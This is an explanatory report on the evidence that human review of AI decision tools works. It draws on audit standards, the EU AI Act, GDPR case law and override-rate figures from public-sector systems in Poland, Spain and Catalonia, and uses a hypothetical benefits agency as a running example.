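# Does Human Oversight of AI Systems Work? Evidence from Interventions, Audit Trails, Model Cards and Vendor Oversight

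## What counts as evidence that human oversight works?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations rely on it where a wrong output can do serious harm, for instance in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use. Showing that oversight works is harder than promising it, because a doctor or an official can sign off every output without noticing that some are wrong. Organisations therefore need operating evidence, meaning records, tests and outcomes showing that a safeguard worked while the system was in use, rather than documents promising that it would.

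In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency buys a tool that screens claims. The supplier is the vendor, and the agency, which uses the tool in its own work, is the deployer. Every month the tool makes 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit, and 200 of them are wrong. Some of these errors would refuse money to people entitled to it, and others would pay people who are not. Caseworkers review each recommendation before it takes effect. These reviewers' job is to check the tool's outputs and intervene.

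One recommendation in 50 is wrong, so a caseworker who clears 50 files a day will meet about one error a day on average, with nothing to mark it out. A caseworker who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. (A real agency would not know the figure of 200 without investigating, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

### Before, during and after

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to try to define effective oversight. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar, considers oversight effective to the extent that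 it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that effective oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By either definition, assigning a person to watch a system does not by itself make oversight effective.

It also matters when the person acts. A reviewer can approve an output before anything happens, supervise a system while it runs, or examine a decision afterwards, perhaps because the person affected has complained. An article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq explains that "human review" is a poor name for all three because advance approval can prevent an action, monitoring can detect one, and correction afterwards can only undo or contain the damage. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who stops a wrong refusal in advance spares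 the claimant entirely, but if an appeal officer reverses it two months later, the claimant has already gone that long without the money.

Specialists often use a different set of labels for oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs of each. A person "in the loop" approves every decision. This is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and under a heavy workload it turns into rubber-stamping. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. A person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. This works at large scale, but harm to individuals is discovered late.

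The agency's caseworkers are in the loop, so the danger to watch for is that they rubber-stamp the tool's outputs. The agency probably also needs someone over the loop, who looks for patterns across many decisions. If the tool wrongly refuses self-employed claimants more often than others, a caseworker who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice, but an analyst with six months of decisions might. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: real-time checks on single outputs, systemic checks on patterns across many outputs, and compliance checks against laws and contracts.

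### What a reviewer needs

The Dagstuhl participants traced the success or failure of oversight to four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*).

The reviewer must have epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what they can do about it. A caseworker who sees only the word "refuse" and a confidence score lacks this access, but may well have it if they can open the claimant's payslips and the eligibility rules.

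Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking an action that the workplace disregards by default. An unattractive option still counts, so a button that halts a whole production line gives the person beside it causal power even if they are reluctant to press it. If the agency's managers routinely reinstated whatever the caseworkers rejected, the "reject" button on the caseworkers' screens would be a pseudo-option.

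A reviewer has self-control when they can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would drift.

Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. Malice is the most obvious way to fail this condition, as when a racist admissions officer uses the power to override to mark down applicants of colour. More ordinary motives probably do more harm in practice. If an agency requires a written justification for rejecting a recommendation but not for approving one, a caseworker who has a doubt but no ready explanation has a reason to approve it.

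Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag, can weaken several of these conditions at once. Sterz and colleagues point out that it becomes more likely as the system improves, because it is rational to pay less attention to a reliable machine. Expertise offers little protection. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

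Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. On this account, an organisation that names a caseworker as the responsible human but withholds the information or authority to act gets neither a morally responsible overseer nor real protection. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control and note that the reviewer can end up as the scapegoat.

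The conditions have limits as a test. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, define it with deliberately flexible words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An agency can use the list to look for weak points, but a job description doesn't show whether the caseworkers have what they need.

### The promise, the mechanism and the proof

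Much confusion about oversight comes from using the word "control" for different things. The Mondaq article separates the stated control, the mechanism that carries it out and the evidence that it operated. At the agency, the stated control is a line in a policy that says a caseworker reviews every recommendation. The mechanism is whatever makes that review happen, including the software that holds a recommendation back until someone acts and the caseworker's training, access to the file, time and freedom to disagree. The evidence is the record of what took place.

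An agency can have some elements of human oversight without the others. A policy can require approval while the software makes approval automatic. A caseworker who has formal authority to reject but must clear several hundred files by the end of the day does not provide the same oversight as a colleague with the same authority and time to use it. A careful reviewer may do excellent work, but the agency cannot demonstrate it if the reviewer leaves no record.

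Evidence about human oversight is kept mainly in audit trails, the records that let someone trace what the system did and what the reviewer did. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to ways of checking them, lists audit trails among the methods for human oversight. But a record that a caseworker clicked "approve" proves little about what they looked at or why they agreed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while actual control is lost, and such arrangements can still produce a tidy file of approvals.

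Buyers of AI tools also receive model cards, documents in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A model card can help an agency's caseworkers understand the tool, but it cannot show how well they check the tool, because the developer wrote the card without having watched them.

### What auditors already know

Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI, and their solution carries over reasonably well. *AS 2201*, a US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing listed companies, distinguishes a control's design effectiveness from its operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control is working as designed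 and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

The standard also ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting the documents and performing the control again independently. Asking staff is not sufficient by itself. At the agency, an auditor would perform the control again by taking a finished file, deciding the claim independently and comparing the result. Tests spread over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one. The PCAOB also says that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

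Auditors issue two kinds of report on outside suppliers, and only one covers whether the supplier's controls work in practice. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, defines a type 1 report as covering the description and design of the controls on a specified date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and it describes the auditor's tests and their results. Under the AUASB's *Types of Reports*, the customer's own auditor can use a type 1 report to understand the supplier but not to reduce detailed testing.

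Security auditing follows the same pattern. A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls in areas such as security, availability and privacy. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, shows that a type 2 report includes an opinion on the controls' design and operation and a list of tests and results. A type 2 report usually covers six to twelve months, according to the accounting publisher Wolters Kluwer (2022).

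Suppose the benefits agency receives both reports. For one, an auditor confirms on 1 March that the software holds every recommendation until a caseworker acts, and that caseworkers can reject recommendations. For the other, an auditor samples decisions from January to June. If claims surge in April and the caseworkers stop opening the files, the second auditor might discover this, but the first could not, because the first audit covered only 1 March.

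An audit report is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recounts a whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a compliance start-up, produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of the allegations. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute that sets the professional standards for SOC work, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against an unnamed compliance vendor.

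The analogy with auditing is imperfect because many financial controls have a right answer that anyone can recompute, such as whether two ledgers agree, while reviewing a benefits recommendation takes judgement. If an auditor checks only that an authorised caseworker opened and approved each file, the control can appear to have operated perfectly for six months even if caseworkers caught none of the wrong recommendations. A test of operation for human oversight therefore has to include whether reviewers notice errors.

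### Ranking the evidence

The evidence that an organisation might offer falls into four broad kinds, which the table puts in rising order of what they can prove.

| Kind of evidence | At the benefits agency | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies and other documents | A rule that a caseworker reviews every recommendation | The agency planned a review and gave someone the job |
| Activity records | A log of 10,000 reviews a month, with times, decisions and reasons | Reviews took place, and how long they took |
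| Tests with known errors | Wrong recommendations that the agency plants among the real ones | Reviewers can notice errors of the planted kind under working conditions |
| Compared outcomes | Final decisions with review, set against what the tool alone would have decided | Review led to fewer or less harmful mistakes |

Documents are the weakest evidence because a badly run agency can produce them as easily as a well-run one. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests of oversight. Their sample checklist items include whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. An auditor can tick both without learning whether the reviewer resists the bias or would ever press the button. They also worry that, without concrete standards, organisations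 could defend virtually any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

Activity records are better evidence, but because of the auditors' asymmetry, they show failure more easily than success. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, states that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. If the agency's log shows 10,000 approvals and no rejections in a month, all 200 errors got through, and no further test is needed to establish that.

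It is much harder to prove from a log that oversight succeeded. Suppose the log shows 200 rejections, exactly the number of wrong recommendations. The caseworkers might still have rejected 200 correct recommendations and approved every wrong one, leaving the agency with 400 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would have made by following every recommendation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend, and combining these with close reading of individual cases, since a high correction rate alone is not a sign of good oversight.

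Tests with known errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes planting faults regularly and tracking the share that reviewers catch over time. This catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject or correct, is the most direct measure of whether they are paying attention. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and the catch rate doesn't measure how many correct recommendations the same reviewers reject.

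*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. The agency currently sends everything to its caseworkers. If it later sent them only the recommendations the tool was unsure about, a high catch rate on those would provide no evidence about mistakes the tool made with confidence.

Compared outcomes rank highest because they show whether oversight reduces harm, which is its purpose. The agency still has to choose what to compare. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where people find and override bad outputs, from the more demanding standard of synergy, where people and AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose review cuts the number of wrong decisions from 200 a month to 170, but caseworkers without the tool would have made 150. Review has improved on the tool's results,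 but the agency would have made fewer mistakes without the tool. *READY or Not* (2026) applies this thinking to AI agents in business. It treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption, and reports the reliability, workload and cost of a specific combination of people and AI.

Outcome comparisons need a reliable way of telling which decisions were wrong. The figure of 200 was simply assumed, but a real agency would need experienced staff to decide a sample of claims again, and they would make mistakes too. In *Beyond accuracy*, "correct" means agreement with labels that people assigned, which may be wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum doubt that some aims, such as fairness, have a clear right answer to test against.

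Empirical testing also takes time and people who know how to run studies, and results from one setting may not transfer to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test where the checklist leaves the answer unclear. The PCAOB's rule that auditors should gather more evidence as the risk attached to a control rises seems a better guide to when an agency should seek stronger evidence. Under that rule, a tool that can cut off someone's income is a reasonable candidate for stronger evidence.

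How often to repeat the tests is unsettled. Langer, Lazar and Baum mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. The case for retesting after an update is strong, because the tool may start making different mistakes. If the vendor changes it in July, the agency's June catch rate was measured on a version it no longer uses.

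## What must organisations prove about human review?

Under European law, organisations must mainly show that their reviewers have the information, training and power to oversee an AI system and step in. They don't have to show that reviewers catch any particular share of errors. The main rules come from the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, and from data protection law, which covers decisions about people. Financial regulators have added their own guidance, and some of their officials doubt that human review is much of a safeguard.

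### What reviewers must be able to do

The central rule is Article 14 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. It must also supply the system in a form that gives reviewers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

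Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and unexpected results. The benefits agency's vendor might warn caseworkers that the tool handles irregular earnings badly. The agency could check that they understood by showing them the tool's recommendations on some seasonal workers' claims and asking which ones they would distrust.

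Reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when they make decisions using the system's recommendations. This is a modest demand, because a caseworker can be aware of the bias and still approve 50 files without reading them.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the tool attaches a confidence score of 90% to a refusal, a caseworker might assume that nine in ten such refusals are right. That may be false, and the caseworker cannot tell from the screen. The vendor has to explain what the score means, and the agency has to check that caseworkers received the explanation.

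Reviewers must also have the power to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or to decide not to use the system at all. The agency can prove part of this with a "reject" button and a list of user permissions. Whether managers let rejections stand matters just as much but is harder to document.

Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", through a stop button or something similar. Switching off a benefits tool isn't safe if it also stops payments, because claimants then go without money until someone restarts it. The agency needs a manual process to fall back on, and it won't know whether that process works until it has rehearsed switching to it.

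Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, Article 14 covers the reviewer's knowledge and power well, but self-control and intentions less well. Apart from the clause on automation bias, its list does not address boredom, fatigue or a workplace that makes approving easier than rejecting.

### Two people for biometric matches

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious damage.

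How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20 out of 100 false matches. About four would get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 20 would if the same lookalikes fool both. Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A deployer can therefore comply by using two colleagues who share the same training and blind spots. To learn what the second check contributes, the deployer would have to test the pair on known false matches.

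### What the deployer owes its reviewers

While Article 14 applies mainly to vendors, the European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps this wording after the July 2026 amendments.

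IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes how teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has the job, but it is poor evidence that they are competent and no evidence that they are supported.

The benefits agency could do better on each count. For competence, it could have caseworkers decide old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. For training, it could record who learned what, and about which version of the tool. For authority, it could point to cases in which a caseworker rejected a recommendation and the rejection stood. Support, perhaps the most neglected item, surely includes time. A caseworker who clears 50 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has nine minutes for each. That may be plenty for a simple renewal but far too little for a self-employed claimant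 with three sources of income.

The Act doesn't specify how many minutes of review are enough. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

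### Which systems, and from when

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor cannot escape these duties just because a person makes the final decision. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Putting a person in the process doesn't change that purpose. The guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot be a reason for calling a system low-risk.

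As a narrow exception, a provider can exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step, preparatory work, or improving something a person has already finished. The degree of human involvement can help show that the task is that limited. Systems that profile people never qualify. A tool that sorts incoming claims by file type might qualify, but the agency's tool, which recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim, almost certainly would not.

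The European Commission states that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were still a consultation draft in May 2026. But their reasoning follows closely from the Act's focus on intended purpose, and a vendor that relied on a different reading would take a considerable risk.

The duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for benefits, hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The draft guidelines give public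 authorities and their suppliers until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already on the market into line, so a benefits agency that already has its tool could have nearly four more years to comply.

### When is human involvement real?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has a significant effect, so the question for the agency is whether its caseworkers play a real part in the decision.

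A deployer can take a decision outside Article 22 by having a person genuinely make it, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The AI Act differs because a vendor cannot get a tool out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. In 2018, European data protection regulators wrote in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

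In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a related question in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in protection, because applicants would have to ask the bank to explain a score that it had not calculated and probably did not understand.

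SCHUFA implies that the benefits agency cannot rely on having a person at the end of the process if that person nearly always follows the tool. But the Court put no figure on "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Because the agency's tool is right 98% of the time, caseworkers who made no mistakes would still follow it in 98% of cases.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at the reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against Uber. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that staff on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the flags. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, and described the human involvement as not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the drivers had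 no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

The SCHUFA judgment relied on a pattern in outcomes, whereas Uber lost because it could not support its description of the review with evidence. The judges did not measure how often reviewers were right in either case. An employer whose reviewers were well qualified, had full access to the file and recorded their reasoning would have a far stronger defence than Uber had, even if those reviewers missed most errors.

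Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The test matters less than it did before the Act, because organisations may now automate most significant decisions as long as they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

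### Doubts among financial regulators

Financial regulators have tried to describe human involvement more precisely. On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI. A bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four classes of human involvement, and the table applies them to the benefits agency.

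| IOSCO class | What the system may do | If the caseworker does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-control | It cannot act; the person uses or ignores its recommendation | The claim waits for the caseworker's own decision |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | The claim waits |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The recommendation takes effect |
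| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement | The recommendation takes effect |

The right-hand column shows the practical difference between the classes. If a staff shortage leaves 2,000 of the month's 10,000 recommendations unreviewed, 2,000 claimants wait when there is a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the tool decides those claims itself and gets about 40 wrong. However, the classes only describe who has the power to act, not how well they use it. IOSCO warned that overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. The toolkit is also non-binding, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes.

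Other officials have gone further. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that firms probably cannot count on a person approving everything that AI agents do. These agents can take many actions in sequence without waiting for instructions, and Breeden said that existing regulatory frameworks were not designed for them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports a broader criticism from executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. They consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

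These are judgements about feasibility and accountability, and neither comes with a measured failure rate. They also aren't a case against all human review. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, still suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. A benefits claim seems much closer to that than to an agent making thousands of trades. If an organisation makes an executive responsible for the whole process, it still has to prove that review works. An executive who has no idea how many errors get through is accountable only in name, as is a caseworker who approves claims without reading them.

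### Could a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green made the most sustained case against these mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The 41 policies he surveyed took broadly three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, insisting that officials keep their discretion, and requiring that human input be "meaningful". All three assume that people can oversee algorithms. Citing experimental research, Green argued that people mostly cannot, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right.

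If Green is correct, mandating human oversight fails as a safeguard, gives flawed tools unearned legitimacy and shifts the blame for bad decisions. An agency that could never defend letting a flawed tool decide benefit claims can defend using it to advise caseworkers, although the decisions may be much the same. When a wrong refusal comes to light, the vendor can blame the agency and the agency can blame the caseworker who clicked "approve", even though managers chose the tool and set the quota of 50 files a day.

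One could reply that this argument counts only against unproven oversight, and that the remedy is to demand proof. Green's own proposal largely does so. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the case. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool, before any caseworker could be blamed for it.

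Parts of this are already appearing in guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposes that firms assess whether overseers are effective, and suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes. It also proposes performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. But the FSB describes its practices as a menu, and firms can choose not to adopt them.

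Proof of effective review would answer Green's worry about empty mandates better than the worry about legitimacy. Suppose the agency shows that its caseworkers catch 160 of the 200 wrong recommendations each month. That is good evidence about the caseworkers, but 40 errors remain, and the evidence could make it easier for the agency to keep a tool it should have replaced. Green would therefore have agencies also answer the separate question of whether the tool belongs in the process at all.

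### No pass mark

Articles 14 and 26 don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, a maximum share of correct outputs that they may wrongly reject, or a time limit within which someone must be able to stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR, the UK test and the IOSCO classes don't set these figures either. The only number in Article 14 is the two people who must confirm a biometric match. Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months and sets a 48-hour limit for authorising certain police searches.

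There is a decent argument for not setting a required catch rate. A rate of 80% might be excellent for subtle errors in benefit claims but alarming for a system that controls a city's water supply. The rate also depends on which errors the tester plants, so an organisation under pressure to reach a fixed number could plant easy ones. Article 14 instead ties the strength of the safeguards to the risk. The European Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, which might make the expectation more concrete.

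Very different standards of review can produce the same paperwork. One agency's caseworkers might catch 160 of 200 errors and another's only 20, yet both agencies could present the same training certificates, job descriptions and user permissions. Until regulators or courts set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, each organisation has to choose its own. It would be wise to choose it before testing the reviewers, since a minimum chosen afterwards is likely to be set just below their score.

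## What do approval and override rates reveal?

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, and the approval rate is the share they let stand. Both are easy to collect because the software that records reviewers' decisions can also count them. As with other activity records, it is easier to use these rates to detect failing oversight than to prove that oversight works. The same problem arises when a programmer approves or refuses the actions of a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

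### The same rate in a good month and a bad one

Reviewers override some outputs that are wrong and some that are right. The override rate therefore combines the catch rate with the false-override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × false-override rate)

At the benefits agency, 200 of the 10,000 recommendations each month are wrong and 9,800 are right. Suppose that in March the caseworkers catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 1% of the correct recommendations. That makes 100 good overrides and 98 bad ones. In April they catch no errors and wrongly reject 198 correct recommendations, or about 2%. The manager sees an override rate of 1.98% in both months.

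Claimants fare much worse in April than in March. In April the agency makes 398 wrong decisions, of which 200 are the tool's errors and 198 are errors the caseworkers added. In March it makes 198, because the caseworkers miss 100 of the tool's errors and add 98 of their own. Even the March total is only two fewer than the 200 wrong decisions the agency would have made by following the tool every time.

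The formula has three unknowns, and the agency observes only their combined result. But if it has a decent estimate of the error rate, it can work out some limits. Suppose 200 recommendations are wrong. If caseworkers override 50 recommendations, they caught at most 25% of the errors. If they override 500, they rejected at least 300 correct recommendations. The agency can learn little from override rates between these extremes.

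### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland gave its job centres a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, reports that the system used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview at a computer. Clerks could accept or refuse each profile, and early statistics indicated that they overrode just under 1 in 100.

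The article doesn't give the exact period or the number of profiles behind this figure, so it is a rough indication from the system's first years. Even so, if the system had put one person in ten into the wrong profile, clerks could have corrected at most about a tenth of those mistakes. Nobody measured how many profiles were wrong, but Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Mistakes could matter because the roughly 30% of people put in the third profile got little help in practice.

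In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the clerks' low override rate does not show that they trusted the computer too much. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. Training clerks who already doubt the tool to be more sceptical would probably achieve little, but giving them more time and protection from blame might help.

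The override count may also miss some of the clerks' influence. During the interview, clerks had to fit a person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could, in principle, choose a different option before the system calculated the profile, and no override would appear in the records. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff in some places adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, which is a use of discretion but not necessarily a correction of an error. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

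### How old is the Spanish figure?

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that determines the protection she receives. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that the calculated risk stays unaltered 95% of the time.

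Eticas took this figure from a work published in 2014, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. Neither gives the number of assessments or the period they covered. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, July 2026), a law article, says that police have changed only about 5% of assessments and credits Eticas. Eticas's 2022 audit and the 2026 article both repeat the 2014 figure, so they are not independent evidence that the rate has stayed stable.

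The denominator also changes as people repeat the figure. Elsewhere in its audit, Eticas writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from 95% of scores staying unaltered. If every officer changed one score in 20, 95% of scores would be unaltered, but every officer would have altered some. If one officer in 20 made all the changes, most women's assessments would depend entirely on the software, and the police force would need a different remedy.

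An agency should calculate the override rate separately for each direction, because staff may be allowed to change decisions in only one. According to Martínez Cristóbal, who again relies on Eticas, officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. The 5% would then show only how often police thought the software had underestimated the danger, since officers who thought it had overestimated the danger could not override it. Suppose the benefits agency had a similar rule, under which caseworkers could turn refusals into grants but not the reverse. If 120 of the 200 errors were wrong refusals, even perfect caseworkers could correct only 60% of all errors.

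VioGén's rules have been updated, but there is no newer count of how often officers override the system. Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025, the officer makes the final decision on the risk level and may agree or disagree with the system. The ministry reports more than 7.1 million risk assessments between July 2007 and January 2025, so the data needed to calculate a proper override rate should exist. But The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

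### An official's estimate from Catalonia

RisCanvi, which informs decisions about leave and parole in Catalonia, estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves, commit violence in prison or break the terms of temporary leave. About 100 of the 750 staff who work with RisCanvi every day are validators, who check whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the official Jordi Camps says the algorithm's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

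Camps gave this estimate in an interview about eleven years after the system was introduced, without specifying a period or number of cases. It equals the Spanish police figure, but the two don't corroborate each other because they concern different tools, staff and decisions. Martínez Cristóbal reports that a 2024 audit by the data firm Dribia found that RisCanvi's full version missed 72% of prisoners at risk of violent reoffending. If that is right, validators who nearly always agree with the tool are probably leaving many of its misses uncorrected.

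More recent evidence concerns prisoners who had no valid score to override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) describes a study of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. For 5,785 of them, or 79%, there was no valid risk assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet carried one out or because it had passed its six-month expiry date. An agreement rate includes only cases in which the system produced an output and someone reviewed it. Validators could have handled every one of those perfectly while most of the prisoners in these incidents went without a current assessment. (The 79% applies to prisoners involved in violence, and the share may be quite different among prisoners in general.)

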